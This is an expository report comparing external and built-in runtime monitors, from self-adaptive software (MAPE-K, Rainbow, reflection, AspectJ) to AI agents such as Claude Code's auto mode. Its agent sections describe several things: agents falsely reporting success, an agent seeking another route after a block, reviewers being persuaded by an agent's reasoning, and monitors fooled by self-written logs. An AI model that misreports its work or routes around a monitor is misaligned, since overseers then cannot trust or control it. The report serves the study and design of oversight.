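# Runtime self-monitoring in self-adaptive software and AI agents: a separate layer or built in?

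## What self-monitoring is, and the ways a monitor can be separate

In runtime self-monitoring, a software system checks its own behaviour while it runs. The aim is to detect faults, and in many designs to correct them, without waiting for a person. Engineers have worked on this since the late 1990s, mostly under the name of self-adaptive software, and the problem has returned with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. In both fields, designers have to decide where to put the monitor, which observes the base system (the software or agent that does the work) and checks whether its behaviour is acceptable. An external monitor is a separate component that observes the base system through defined interfaces. A built-in monitor is part of the base system and shares its code, computation or judgement.

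When requests reach a web service faster than its servers can answer them, a queue forms and customers wait longer. A programmer can have the service detect this from inside with a timeout. If a database call gets no answer within, say, two seconds, the code abandons it and raises an exception, and an exception handler tries again or returns an error page. This takes little effort, responds immediately, and works right where the problem occurs, but it covers only one call. If a page makes ten database calls in turn and each takes 1.9 seconds, the customer waits nineteen seconds and no timeout fires. In his lecture slides, Garlan (2017), a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, lists "softer" anomalies among the things that timeouts and exceptions handle badly.

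A separate component, working from outside, measures how long customers wait for a page and starts another server when the wait exceeds a limit. It would detect the nineteen-second page, but without further measurements it could not identify the slow call or determine whether the database caused the delay.

### Self-adaptive software and its feedback loop

*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025) adopts a definition from the software engineer Danny Weyns that has two principles. The external principle is that a self-adaptive system reaches its goals in the face of change and uncertainty with little or no human help. The internal principle is that the system has two distinct parts, a managed system and a managing system. The managed system, also called the base system, does the job users want done. The managing system is a feedback loop that observes the managed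 system and its surroundings and adjusts how the managed system does that job. In the web service, the managed system answers requests, and the managing system makes sure they are answered quickly enough with no more servers than necessary.

Read strictly, the internal principle settles part of this report's question by definition. A service that copes with heavy load through timeouts scattered across its code might satisfy the external principle and still not count as self-adaptive. But Abuseta and Swesi (2015), in *Design Patterns for Self Adaptive Systems Engineering*, accept an internal approach to self-adaptation, in which the adaptation logic and the application are intertwined, though they add that most existing work takes the external approach. In the older tradition of computational reflection, a program computes about its own computation.

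The standard design for the managing part is MAPE-K, which stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, over shared knowledge. In *Rainbow*, Garlan, Cheng and colleagues (2004) tested their framework for external adaptation on a system that illustrates these steps. In it, web clients send requests to groups of servers, and the servers in a group take requests from a shared queue.

The monitor step takes in raw readings from software probes, pieces of code that each measure something in the running system, such as a client's response time, the load on a server group, or the bandwidth of a connection. Abuseta and Swesi, who call the probes sensors, distinguish those that report at fixed intervals from those that report only when something happens, such as a reading crossing a threshold. The monitor step filters and combines the readings into a description of the system's current state, which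 it stores and passes on.

The analyse step checks that state, together with earlier ones, for conditions that count as trouble. The web example has one such condition for each client, which is met when the client's response time goes over a set maximum. The analyse step then issues what Abuseta and Swesi call an adaptation request, which signals that something has to change and includes the information needed to decide what.

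Planning turns the request into a list of operations. In the web example, the strategy runs two tests in order. If the load on the client's server group is above its limit, the strategy adds a server to the group. If the load is fine but the bandwidth between the client and the group has dropped below a minimum, it moves the client to a better group. If neither condition holds, it makes no change, and the client stays slow because no rule covers the cause.

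The execute step carries out the plan by sending commands to effectors, the components through which a managing layer changes the base system. A new server starts and joins the group. The loop then begins again with new readings, which show whether the response time has come down.

All four steps draw on the shared knowledge, which holds the stored states, the goals and the self-model. The self-model is a representation of the running system that the loop keeps up to date. Here, it records which clients connect to which server groups and how loaded each group is. Slides from IBM (2004) show a typical goal: 99.5 per cent availability for an application server between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m.

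The steps overlap more than the acronym suggests. In the IBM slides, which follow the handling of a missing file, the monitor step correlates events into a recognisable symptom and passes it on for analysis. Abuseta and Swesi leave the symptoms to the analyser, and they complain that designers keep defining the monitor so that it overlaps with the analyser. The word "monitor" therefore has a narrow sense, in which it only gathers and filters data, and a wide one, in which it also does the analyser's job of judging the data. The wide sense matters for oversight, because people worry more about the independence of the component that decides whether response times are acceptable than about that of the component that records them.

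*Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems through Feedback Loops* (Brun, Di Marzo Serugendo and colleagues, 2009) gives questions that a designer has to answer for each step of the loop. These include how often the software probes should take a reading, whether there is enough data to infer the state of the system, how much history the analysis will need, and whether the effectors have enough control over the process to bring it to the desired state. For example, a loop that detects a slowdown perfectly but has no spare servers can only report it.

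MAPE-K comes from IBM. In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's head of research, presented a programme called autonomic computing, named after the part of the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and body temperature without conscious attention. The motive was the cost and difficulty of running large computer systems by hand. In *The dawning of the autonomic computing era*, Ganek and Corbi (2003) attributed about 40 per cent of outages to operator error, which they blamed on the complexity of the systems and the pressure to decide within seconds rather than on the operators' training.

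The loop appears in Kephart and Chess (2003), *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. They describe an autonomic manager, which contains the four steps and the knowledge, coupled to one or more managed elements. A managed element could be a printer, a database or a large legacy system, and would be essentially the same as in ordinary computing, perhaps with some changes to let the manager observe and control it. The two parts were separate largely because IBM expected designers to add managers gradually to existing systems. Although their paper gave the field its separate layer, Kephart and Chess thought the distinction between manager and managed element might eventually become merely conceptual, or "melt away" and leave integrated elements with few constraints on their internal structure.

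### Where a monitor can sit in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The model only produces text. A surrounding program sends it the task and the conversation so far, carries out any request it finds in the output, such as a command to run, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. A monitor can sit at almost any point in this cycle. InfoQ (2026) describes two checks in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. One inspects what the tools return (file contents, shell output, web pages) before the model reads it, and the other reviews each action the model proposes before the surrounding program carries it out. Further in, a monitor can read the model's chain of thought, which is the written reasoning that precedes an answer or action, or the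 numerical values inside the network. The developer can also ask the model to check its own work. Further out, the operating system can record which files and network addresses the agent touched, regardless of what the model wrote about them.

### Six meanings of "separate"

Separating a monitor from the system it monitors involves about six choices, and a designer can make most of them independently. In the web service example, they looked like a single choice between putting the monitor inside or outside.

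The most familiar way to separate a monitor is in the code. Programmers can write the monitoring instructions in their own module and leave the application's source unchanged. *An Investigation of the Monitoring Activity in Self Adaptive Systems* (Abuseta, 2016) describes how to do this with aspect-oriented programming. The programmer writes an "aspect", which is similar to a class, and specifies the events at which it should run, such as before and after every call to a certain method. The tooling then inserts the aspect's instructions at those events. Although its source code is separate, the monitor runs in the same process as the application, so they share memory and permissions, and a crash that stops one also stops the other.

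A monitor with its own process and permissions avoids that problem. Whether a monitor runs in its own process depends little on its code. *SWIM*, by Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan, presents a simulated web application that researchers can use to compare adaptation methods. The application's adaptation manager can be an outside program that connects over a network or a module inside the simulation, and the same decision rules could run in either place. The developers recommend the inside version for speed, because a laptop can then simulate 18 hours of traffic, with 29 million requests to 60 servers, in five minutes. A monitor can also be split between processes. Ganek and Corbi describe a proposed standard under which programmers embed measuring calls in an application and an outside agent captures the data, so the software probe is built in and the judgement is external. A monitor with its own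 process may still lack separate permissions. If it runs under the same user account as the base system, either can usually shut the other down.

A monitor can also be separate in the information it receives. Even a monitor in its own process may see only what the base system shows it, or may see so much that the base system can influence its decisions. Claude Code restricts what its action reviewer sees. According to Backslash Security, a security vendor, the reviewer does not see the agent's reasoning, because that reasoning might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It compares the user's request with the action about to run. The separation is only partial, since the agent and the reviewer both work from the user's request, and a misleading request could mislead both.

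An AI agent's monitor can also be separate by being a different model, or a model with different training. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quotes Anthropic's documentation as saying that a "separate classifier model" reviews each action, and infers that this was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. If a user had also chosen Sonnet 4.6 to run the agent, the reviewer would have had its own instructions and its own restricted view, but the same network, including any blind spots that network had. Even two different models from one developer may share much of their training, so how independent they are depends on how the developer made them.

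A monitor has authority to act when its verdict takes effect whether or not the base system complies. Ganek and Corbi describe five levels of progress toward autonomic computing, two of which differ on just this point. At the "predictive" level, the system monitors itself and recommends actions for staff to approve, and at the "adaptive" level it takes the actions itself. The monitoring software could be identical at both. Claude Code's auto mode has one monitor without this authority and one with it. The first checks incoming text and, when it finds something suspicious, adds a warning that the model may or may not heed. The second checks actions and can block them, but a block doesn't end the task, and Claude looks for another way to complete it, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

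Finally, a monitor can be organisationally separate, meaning that the people who build or run it answer to someone other than the people who build the base system. Kephart and Chess expected that customers of a computing service would want to verify its behaviour, both before signing an agreement and while the service was running. They suggested that the supplier could attach a testing method to the description of the service. A customer who relied on that method would be a separate organisation, but would be running the supplier's own test. Auto mode has less separation of this kind, since Anthropic supplies both the agent and its reviewer. There is more in the older arrangement, in which Claude Code asks the user to approve each command or file change, because the user is a human being who usually works for somebody else and can refuse. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*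 reports that people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention to what they are approving, so a monitor can be separate in nearly every respect and still do little monitoring.

Disputes about whether a monitor should be separate often depend on which of these meanings is intended. Garlan and colleagues argue for external mechanisms because they want modules that engineers can analyse, modify and reuse across systems. That argument is mostly about code, and much of it would hold for a module that ran in the same process as the application. The argument for hiding an agent's reasoning from its reviewer is about information, and it would hold even if one team had written the agent and the reviewer in a single file. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other, since a monitor that is easier to maintain because it has its own module may be no harder to fool.

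## The case for a separate monitoring layer

Engineers who favour an external monitor usually begin with the weaknesses of built-in mechanisms. *Rainbow*, by Garlan and colleagues, names two such mechanisms, exceptions and fault-tolerant protocols (algorithms that keep a distributed system working when one of its parts fails). Both tend to be specific to one application and tightly bound to its code, which makes them hard to modify and expensive to build, since each new application needs its own. They also usually treat a fault only where it occurs.

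Suppose the company behind the web service decides that customers may wait three seconds for a page instead of two. If the limit exists only as timeouts spread through the code, a programmer has to find them all and work out how they add up over a whole page. With an external layer, the programmer changes one number in one place. The company could also use the component that measures waiting times for its other websites, which it could not do with the timeouts. If the company bought the application without its source code, it can't add an exception handler, but it may still be able to measure the traffic and start more servers.

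Garlan and colleagues claim only that external mechanisms are the better engineering solution "in principle". They see two obstacles: systems differ too much in structure for one monitor to suit them all, and building a new monitor for each system would cost too much. Rainbow is their attempt to overcome both.

Its central idea, that a program should reason about a running system through a model of that system's architecture, was not new. Garlan and colleagues cite Oreizy and colleagues (1999) for it, and *Towards robust self-managed systems* (Kramer and Magee, 2008) describes that earlier work as a general outline of an architectural approach to managing both adaptation and evolution. The approach then became the norm. *Model-Driven Engineering of Self-Adaptive Software with EUREMA* (Vogel and Giese, 2014) cites a 2009 survey by Salehie and Tahvildari for the term "external approach" and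 the observation that self-adaptive software typically follows it. In 2025 Mahdavi Hezavehi still called architecture-based adaptation an established approach. This popularity is weak evidence that the approach is better, because the strict definition of a self-adaptive system requires a separate managing part, which excludes most built-in mechanisms.

### The parts of Rainbow

An architectural model is a graph. Its nodes, called components, represent things like clients, servers and databases, and its edges, called connectors, are the paths between them. Both can have properties, such as a server's load or a connection's bandwidth. The model also has constraints, such as that every client connects to exactly one group of servers. A change to the system is valid only if the constraints hold afterwards, so no repair may leave a client without a connection. Software architects normally use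 such a graph at design time, but Rainbow keeps it up to date while the system runs and uses it as the self-model.

The graph gives the external layer a view of the whole system. No single server has the information that its group is overloaded while another is idle, so something else has to compare the groups.

Rainbow has three layers. The system layer interacts directly with the running software. It contains the probes, the effectors, and a resource discovery service that finds spare components, such as an idle server, when a repair needs one.

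The architecture layer works only on the graph. Gauges turn the raw measurements into properties of the model, for instance by averaging a series of delays. A model manager stores the graph, and a constraint evaluator periodically checks it for violations. If the evaluator finds one, it triggers an adaptation, and an adaptation engine chooses the repair and has it carried out.

The translation layer sits between these two because the graph and the machines use different vocabularies. The graph might contain an element called "server group 2", while the network has only addresses. The translation layer stores the mappings and applies them in both directions. An external monitor works from a description of the system, so if a mapping is out of date, a correct decision about the graph can become a wrong command to a machine.

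All this machinery stays the same from one system to the next. Developers supply the knowledge specific to each system: the component types, their properties, the constraints, the operations that can change the system, and the strategies that combine those operations into repairs. Similar systems can share some of this knowledge.

### A slow client, step by step

Before writing any rules for the web system with groups of servers, Garlan and colleagues used queueing theory to work out what determines a client's response time. They found two quantities that Rainbow could monitor, server load and available bandwidth, so the repair strategy tests both.

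Each client in the model has an invariant, a condition that should always hold:

$$\text{responseTime} < \text{maxResponseTime}$$

In their experiment, the maximum allowed response time was two seconds. Suppose one client's pages start taking three seconds. A software probe records the delays, a gauge combines them, and the client's response time in the model changes to three seconds. At its next check, the constraint evaluator finds that the invariant fails, and the adaptation engine runs the strategy attached to that invariant, with this client as the input.

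The strategy looks up the client's server group in the graph and checks the group's load. If the load is over its limit, the strategy requests another server. Resource discovery finds an idle one, the translation layer converts the operation into commands for a particular machine, and an effector carries them out.

The strategy then ends and returns "true" without checking the bandwidth. This means that it made a repair, but only later measurements can show whether the repair worked. If the connection was also too slow, the client will still be waiting at a later check, and the strategy will run again. Once the load is within its limit, the strategy tests the bandwidth and, if it is too low, moves the client to the best group it can find. If neither test finds a cause, the strategy returns "false".

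The whole strategy is fewer than twenty short lines long. An engineer can read it, see that it checks load before bandwidth, and reverse the order without opening the client or server code. In practice, this is how an external module can be analysed and modified. Building the same strategy into the clients or servers would be awkward, because a client doesn't ordinarily have access to the servers' load, and a server doesn't have access to a client's total waiting time.

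### How well Rainbow worked

Garlan and colleagues ran this system on eleven machines and five routers and overloaded the network. Without Rainbow, once a client's delay rose above two seconds, it never came back down. With Rainbow making repairs, delays soon returned to normal. This is good evidence that the loop works under the loads they chose. But they compared Rainbow with a system that did not adapt, so the experiment doesn't show whether a well-designed internal mechanism would have done as well.

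In the experiment, Rainbow also responded more slowly than a two-second timeout would, taking several seconds to notice a problem and several more to fix it. In a second example, a videoconferencing system, two repairs took about 2.1 and 2.7 seconds, with more than half of that time spent in the system layer. Garlan and colleagues concluded that their approach best suits system-wide repairs and trends that last a while.

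The videoconferencing system was mainly a test of reuse. One of its rules moves a handheld user to a better relay when bandwidth drops, and another moves users to a cheaper gateway when the cost per user gets too high. Both examples used the same software probes for load and bandwidth, but they needed different effectors because each effector works on only one type of component and the two systems had no components in common. Rainbow had about 102,000 lines of code, of which only about 1,800 lines of code and data were not reusable. However, the same team built the framework and both examples, and it chose two systems that needed performance monitoring, which made sharing easier. An industrial trial came later.

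The two systems also raised the problem of conflicting concerns, which does not arise when a monitor handles only one. A repair that improves performance may push the cost over its limit. Garlan and colleagues leave this unsolved but suggest that a single score combining both concerns could settle such conflicts. An external layer at least gives engineers one place to put the score.

The claim about old software is the least well supported. Rainbow needs "hooks", points where it can measure and change the base system. Garlan and colleagues expect that general tools will provide many of the measurements, and that developers can put wrappers around old components to make them controllable. That is plausible, but the clients and servers in their web example already had remote interfaces for the effectors to use, so the experiment didn't test how hard it is to add Rainbow to a program whose designers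 never expected it. Measuring such a program is probably much easier than changing it.

Rainbow is also a single central program, and its developers acknowledge the worry that it could be a single point of failure. If it crashes, the web service keeps running, but nothing detects a slow client or adds a server.

Vogel and Giese raise a different objection. Engineers can replace Rainbow's strategies while it runs, but they can't easily rearrange its feedback loop or add a second one, because the framework prescribes a single loop and lets developers customise only parts of it. Vogel and Giese say such frameworks reduce development work but are less flexible as a result. In their own language, EUREMA, engineers draw each feedback loop as a model, which an interpreter executes directly. One loop can then serve as an external layer for another, observing and altering it much as the lower loop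 alters the base system.

### Kramer and Magee's three layers

Kramer and Magee had already proposed a stack of this kind, based on Gat's earlier design for robots. Its layers differ in the decisions they handle and the time allowed for them.

The bottom layer, component control, contains the components that do the application's work. It reports their status to the layer above, which can create, delete, connect and adjust them. It also makes quick corrections. In the web service, this layer would include the servers, their queues and something like the timeouts.

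Above it, change management holds ready-made plans, each listing the actions to take in a particular situation. If a server fails, for instance, a plan might start a replacement and connect it to the queue. This layer adds the ability to rearrange the components, and it can respond quickly because the plans already exist.

Goal management, the top layer, makes new plans from the current state and a precise statement of what the system should achieve. It runs when change management has no plan for the situation or when someone gives the system a new goal. If an entire data centre went offline and no existing plan covered that, goal management would have to work out how to keep response times acceptable with the remaining servers, then pass the new plan down. Planning can take much longer, so Kramer and Magee separate it from the layers that need to react at once.

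Rainbow's strategies correspond roughly to the middle layer. An engineer wrote them in advance, and Rainbow has no higher layer to supply a new one when neither load nor bandwidth explains the delay.

Kramer and Magee's design has a separate managing part but keeps some of the monitoring inside the base system. The bottom layer is responsible for detecting and reporting situations that its current configuration can't handle. If it fails to detect one, the layers above may never receive a report of the problem.

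Kramer and Magee call the design a reference architecture, which identifies the functions a system needs, rather than a blueprint for code. They list problems that remained hard, including planning while the system runs and reconfiguring components without causing bad behaviour during the change. Planning was an obstacle in a three-layer system from 2009 that Vogel and Giese describe. It generated its plans before deployment and could not make new ones at runtime, so its top layer could not help with unexpected situations.

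*MORPH* (Braberman, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2015), a later reference architecture that Kramer helped to design, divides the problem differently. It distinguishes a system's configuration (its components, their connections and their settings) from its behaviour (how it coordinates those components). For example, adding a server changes the configuration, while having the service check a cache before it queries the database changes the behaviour. MORPH adapts each independently while coordinating the two.

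### An outside runtime for an AI agent

In *VIGIL*, Cruz (2025) makes much the same case about AI agents. Agents repeat failing calls, report success before anything has succeeded, and keep no record of how they failed, so a developer ends up editing the prompt by hand. Some agents critique their own work as they go, but Cruz wants a second program outside the agent, partly because the agent's own reasoning may be faulty. VIGIL reads the record of what the agent did and proposes repairs, but does none of the agent's tasks.

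The agent writes a log with one line per event, giving the time, the type of event, whether it succeeded and any details. VIGIL reads up to 500 recent events, typically from the past 24 hours. Fixed rules turn each event into what Cruz calls an emotion. A success becomes relief, for example, while a failure with a delay of three minutes might become frustration with an intensity of 0.9 out of 1. These are scores with unusual names, and Cruz does not suggest that VIGIL feels anything. The scores fade with time according to

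$$I_{\text{decayed}} = I \cdot 0.5^{\,(t'-t)/h}$$

where $I$ is the original intensity, $t'-t$ is the time since the event in hours, and $h$ is the half-life, normally 12 hours. A frustration of 0.8 at breakfast therefore counts as 0.4 by the evening. VIGIL merges repeats of the same complaint within five minutes into one stronger entry, so that a burst of identical errors doesn't swamp everything else.

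Next, VIGIL sorts the results into successes to keep, opportunities, and failures to repair. From these it produces a new version of the agent's prompt and a proposed patch to its code. It may rewrite only a marked section of the prompt, and it abandons the update if any byte of the protected section has changed. The patch is a file for a developer to review. In Rainbow's terms, VIGIL has gauges and an adaptation engine, but a person has to act as the effector for code changes.

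Cruz tested VIGIL on Robin-A, a reminder-setting agent that Cruz built for such tests. In all twelve logged events, Robin-A told the user that the reminder was set when the server had not yet confirmed it. Confirmation took 97 seconds on average. No call failed outright, so an exception handler would not have caught the fault. VIGIL identified it and proposed that the agent wait for confirmation. After the changes, premature messages fell from twelve to none, and the average delay fell to 8 seconds.

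This was an easy test on one artificial agent. VIGIL's library of repairs already included a strategy for making an agent wait for confirmation, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a fault its author had not anticipated. Cruz did not compare it with an agent that checked its own log, or with a developer who briefly read the log's twelve lines. The shorter delay is also hard to explain, since waiting for a confirmation prevents a false message but doesn't make the confirmation arrive sooner.

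During the test, VIGIL's own diagnostic tool crashed because of a programming error. VIGIL reported the error clearly, which was useful, suggested two ways to fix it, and produced a rougher diagnosis from data it had already stored. By Cruz's account, someone then corrected the error manually, following VIGIL's suggestion, and ran the program again. The system therefore did not repair itself, although Cruz presents it as having done so and writes that no external intervention was necessary. VIGIL also doesn't watch the agent continuously. A person has to start each run, and each run examines only past events, so VIGIL could not have stopped any of the premature messages.

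Cruz also claims that being outside the agent gives VIGIL "epistemic independence", meaning that it can assess what happened independently of the agent. VIGIL does have its own code and runs separately, but all its information about the agent's behaviour comes from a log that the agent produced. If Robin-A had logged confirmations that never arrived, VIGIL would have counted them as successes. Rainbow's information was more independent, because it measured bandwidth with a separate network tool and did not have to rely on reports from the web service.

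*Epi-Logic* (Wetzk, 2026) proposes a monitor that checks whether an agent's assumptions still fit the situation. For example, a legal research agent might reason carefully from a statute that parliament has since replaced. Its answers would be consistent and well written, and reading them more closely wouldn't reveal the problem, but a monitor with access to the current register of laws could find it. Wetzk therefore requires the monitor to have at least one relevant source of information that the agent neither produces nor passes on.

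Wetzk gives two reasons why such a monitor could do better than the agent. Its task can be easier, because a program can check the assumptions against a finite written list of conditions, whereas it may take months to find out whether the agent's advice was right. And if the monitor has all the agent's information and more, the best possible monitor can do at least as well as the best possible self-check. Neither reason strictly requires a separate layer, since a developer could give the agent the register and the list. Wetzk proposes an experiment, which nobody has run, that would help separate these effects by testing the monitor with and without the outside information, and against an agent that critiques itself with the same amount of computing. Wetzk describes the paper as conceptual and its propositions as hypotheses, so it gives reasons to expect an advantage but no evidence of one.

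### Language models inside the monitor

Language models are also used in the managing layer, including when the base system is ordinary software. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys these uses by step of the MAPE-K loop. In the monitor step, a language model can turn free-form log messages into structured data, or spot an entry that is odd given the entries around it. Related neural networks can fill in missing measurements and forecast the next ones. In the analyse and plan steps, a model can use documentation written for people to reason about possible changes, or several models in different roles can discuss what to do. Other models help write the self-model or explain the loop's decisions to an operator.

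Rainbow's constraint evaluator can check only conditions someone has written on properties of the graph. It can compare three seconds with two, but it can't work out from an unfamiliar error message that a password has expired. A language model often can, without a gauge designed for that message, which is its attraction. Much of this is still potential, however. Li and colleagues found few studies in the main venues for self-adaptive systems and had to draw on neighbouring fields, so their survey is partly a list of ideas from those fields that ought to transfer.

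A language model used as the monitor is fallible in a new way. Rainbow's rule for slow clients can be wrong, for example if an engineer sets the limit too high, but anyone can read it and work out what it will do for every combination of load and bandwidth. Nobody can do that with a language model given the same measurements. It may miss a fault or report one that doesn't exist, and a small change in the wording of a log entry may change its answer. Li and colleagues caution that a language model's output simulates human reasoning, and that this doesn't mean the model reasons as symbolic programs do. Using a language model undermines part of the original case for an external layer, because engineers can still replace such a monitor, and perhaps reuse it elsewhere, but can no longer analyse it by reading its rules.

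One response is to limit what the language model decides. In VIGIL, ordinary code scores the events, applies the thresholds, enforces the order of the steps and raises an error if the model calls a tool out of turn. Cruz leaves the model to do the higher-level reasoning and draft the patches, which a developer can inspect before using. Fixed rules make the diagnosis easier to check, but they give up much of the flexibility that made a language model attractive, since they can score only the kinds of event their author thought of. The design can still have ordinary bugs, as the crash in VIGIL's diagnostic tool showed.

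Another response is to check the monitor. Developers can run it on recorded cases where they know the right answer and count its false alarms and misses. Misses are harder to count in real use, because a fault the monitor overlooked may go unnoticed until something else reveals it. Wetzk concedes that adding a monitor raises the question of who checks it, and that the proposal does not resolve this question logically. Instead, Wetzk would have people review past alarms and changes to the monitor, and keep a human accountable for critical decisions.

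## The case for building monitoring into the system

In Cruz's test, the reminder agent told users twelve times that a reminder was set before the server had confirmed it. VIGIL detected this later from the log. A line or two of code in the agent's own program, run just before each message was sent, could have checked for the confirmation and held the message back, without a log or a second program.

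The example shows most of the advantages of a built-in monitor. The monitor can read the base system's state directly instead of inferring it from outside measurements. It doesn't need a second model of the system, which could become inaccurate over time. It also reacts without delay and can change what the system is about to do, whereas a monitor like VIGIL can only report on what the system has already done.

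*Computational reflection*, Maes's survey of self-inspecting programs, gives an example where the program's current state matters more. A function in the programming language Lisp searches a family tree of records for one with a certain attribute, calling itself again to move from each record to its parent. If someone has accidentally made a record its own ancestor, the function keeps calling itself until the memory reserved for calls runs out.

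The programmer can attach a handler, a piece of code that runs when this happens. The handler starts from the record that the function was examining and follows the parents, keeping a list of those it has met so it can distinguish a loop from a very tall tree. If it finds a loop, it stops the search and reports the error. If the tree is just tall, it provides more memory and the search continues from where it stopped. An outside monitor that measured only memory use would get the same readings in both cases. It could restart the program, but that would lose the work and, if there was a loop, the program would fail again in the same way.

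### Programs that compute about themselves

The theory behind such mechanisms is computational reflection, in which a program computes about its own computation. Smith's MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I* (1982), showed how to build a system that reasons about its own reasoning and acts on the results. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), Smith set out three requirements for such a system. It needs an account of itself stored inside it, a systematic connection between that account and the system, and a vantage point far enough away to bring the system into focus but close enough to show the important details.

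Smith illustrates this with someone who capsizes a canoe in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. The canoeist needs to know what they were doing when the boat went over, and a general description of themselves would be useless. Their thinking also has to change how they paddle next time. Finally, they need somewhere to stand while they think, and the shore provides it.

In *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987), Maes calls a representation causally connected to its subject if a change in either one produces a corresponding change in the other. Her example is a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A reflective system is causally connected in this way to a representation of itself.

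Smith and Maes wrote about programming languages. In 2009 Andersson, de Lemos and colleagues applied the same ideas to whole systems in *Reflecting on Self-Adaptive Software Systems*. They divide a reflective system into a base level, which does the work users want, and a meta level, which contains the self-model and the computation that uses it. The meta level can inspect the self-model and reason about it, which is called introspection, or change it, which is called intercession. The causal connection carries any change down to the base level. In the web service, the meta level would use introspection to compare the load on two server groups, and intercession to add a server to one group in the model, which would start a real server.

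### When the implementation is the self-model

While a program runs, the computer keeps a record called a stack frame for each unfinished function call. The frame holds the values of the function's variables and the place where the program should continue afterwards. Debuggers, which programmers use to examine a running program, read these frames. Smith points out that stack frames describe the program and are always available and always true, because the program uses them to run. If a frame gives a variable the value 7, the value is 7, because the frame is the only record of it.

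Smith extended this idea to a whole language, 3-Lisp. Programs in 3-Lisp can access their interpreter, the program that carries out their instructions, in the language's own terms. At any point, a program can obtain a representation of its variables and of what it was going to do next, alter either, and continue. In principle the interpreter needs another interpreter to run it, and so on without end, but Smith showed that a finite program can produce the same behaviour. Smith and Maes use the term procedural reflection for designs like this, in which the implementation also serves as the self-model, so the model is automatically consistent with the system.

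The drawback, according to Maes, is that one representation has to both run efficiently and be a good basis for reasoning about the system, and these requirements often conflict. Declarative reflection avoids the conflict with a separate self-model of statements about the system, such as a limit on its running time. Designers can choose these statements for clarity, but something has to keep the statements and the system consistent. In 1987 Maes thought it an open question how far anyone could build this, and she treated the two kinds of reflection as ends of a continuum.

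Rainbow's graph is close to the declarative end. Its rule that response times stay below a maximum is a statement about the system, and the gauges, the translation layer and the effectors exist largely to keep the graph and the machines in agreement. Any of these components can fail. Andersson and colleagues attribute uncertainty in such designs to the model, which simplifies the system and may be inaccurate, and to the causal connection, which may not hold. They describe a network of traffic cameras in which each camera has a self-healing part with a list of the things the camera depends on, including neighbouring cameras. This part sends the neighbours periodic requests to confirm that they are still working. If a neighbour breaks down just after responding, the list is wrong until the next request.

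This is the best argument for procedural self-models, but the camera example also shows how little such a model covers. A camera's stack frames always describe its own program accurately, but they don't include whether the camera down the road has lost power. To track that, even a built-in monitor needs a second model, which can go out of date. The web service needs one too, because part of a customer's wait happens in the network, outside any server's memory.

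A self-model can also be accurate and still omit details a monitor needs. In her survey, Maes compares three accurate representations of the Lisp interpreter. The first treats interpretation as a single step, so a program can act before or after the step but can't change how it works. The second breaks the step into cases, which lets a program alter details such as how the interpreter looks up variables. The third describes registers and memory addresses, which suits analysis of the program's time and memory use but leaves the interpreter's recursive structure implicit. Maes adds that no representation contains complete information about its subject, and that every reflective system has a core it must leave unmodified to keep running.

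She also warns that if a program handles its own errors, its programmer may never learn that they occurred, and an error such as a missing value is often the first sign of a bug. She therefore advises against using reflection to handle errors while a system is in development. A program that can modify itself is also harder to understand, because its source code may no longer describe what runs. Garlan and colleagues wanted engineers to be able to read a repair strategy and predict what it will do. A reflective program loses some of that predictability unless its designers restrict what it may change.

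### Why reflection does not settle where the monitor goes

Andersson and colleagues argue that computational reflection is necessary for any self-adaptive system. This requirement doesn't favor either location for the monitor, because reflection in their sense covers external layers too. They treat Rainbow's repairs for a slow client as an advanced case of meta-level computation. In their terms, a web service and its external managing layer together form one reflective system.

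Maes also wanted monitoring code kept separate from the rest of the program. She criticised earlier object-oriented languages for allowing data about a book to sit in the same object as data about the program's representation of the book. A programmer who found a field called "Author" might not be able to tell whether it meant the writer of the book or the programmer who had created the object. Her own language, 3-KRS, gives every object a meta-object, which holds all the information about how the object works, including how it prints, inherits properties and is copied. Maes insists that the object and meta-object be "physically separated", with a standard way of communicating.

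This separation makes monitoring easier. To trace a program, a programmer normally adds statements to it and removes them afterwards, often introducing new errors. In 3-KRS, the programmer instead temporarily replaces an object's meta-object with one that prints a message before and after each evaluation, leaving the object itself unchanged. The programmer can keep such meta-objects in a library and attach them to other programs, much like the reuse Garlan and colleagues wanted from an external layer. But the object and meta-object belong to the same running program, so only their code and data are separate, and a crash would stop both.

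Andersson and colleagues praise the clear split between levels, but they doubt that full "transparency" is the right aim for concerns such as self-healing, where the two levels are tightly connected. Transparency is their term for the degree to which a designer can add a meta level without changing the base system. They suggest that disciplined ways of integrating the levels might be better. Their traffic cameras had no transparency, because the designers had to give each camera special interfaces through which the self-healing part could examine and repair it. In *Endogenous Versus Exogenous Self-Management*, Weyns, Haesevoets and colleagues describe designs that go further and drop the distinct managing layer, so that the components adapt themselves and cooperate to adapt the whole system.

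### Writing the monitor apart and weaving it in

Gregor Kiczales told the magazine *Software Development*, in an interview that Dr. Dobb's hosts online, that his research group at Xerox PARC had first worked on reflection and meta-objects, which had "almost too much power". The group then moved on to a more restricted technique, which Kiczales and six colleagues presented in *Aspect-oriented programming* (1997). They had found that neither procedures nor objects could capture certain important design decisions in one place. Programmers had to scatter the code for those decisions throughout the program, and the resulting "tangled" code was excessively difficult to develop and maintain. The timeouts in the web service are a small example of this.

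An aspect gathers such code in one place, and a tool called a weaver inserts it into the program. The nineteen-second page, with its ten database calls of 1.9 seconds each, needs a monitor that adds up the calls. In AspectJ, the extension to Java that came out of Kiczales's project, it could look like this:

```java
aspect PageWaitMonitor {
    Object around(): call(* Database.query(..)) {
        long start = System.currentTimeMillis();
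        Object result = proceed();
        Page.current().addWait(System.currentTimeMillis() - start);
        return result;
    }
}
```

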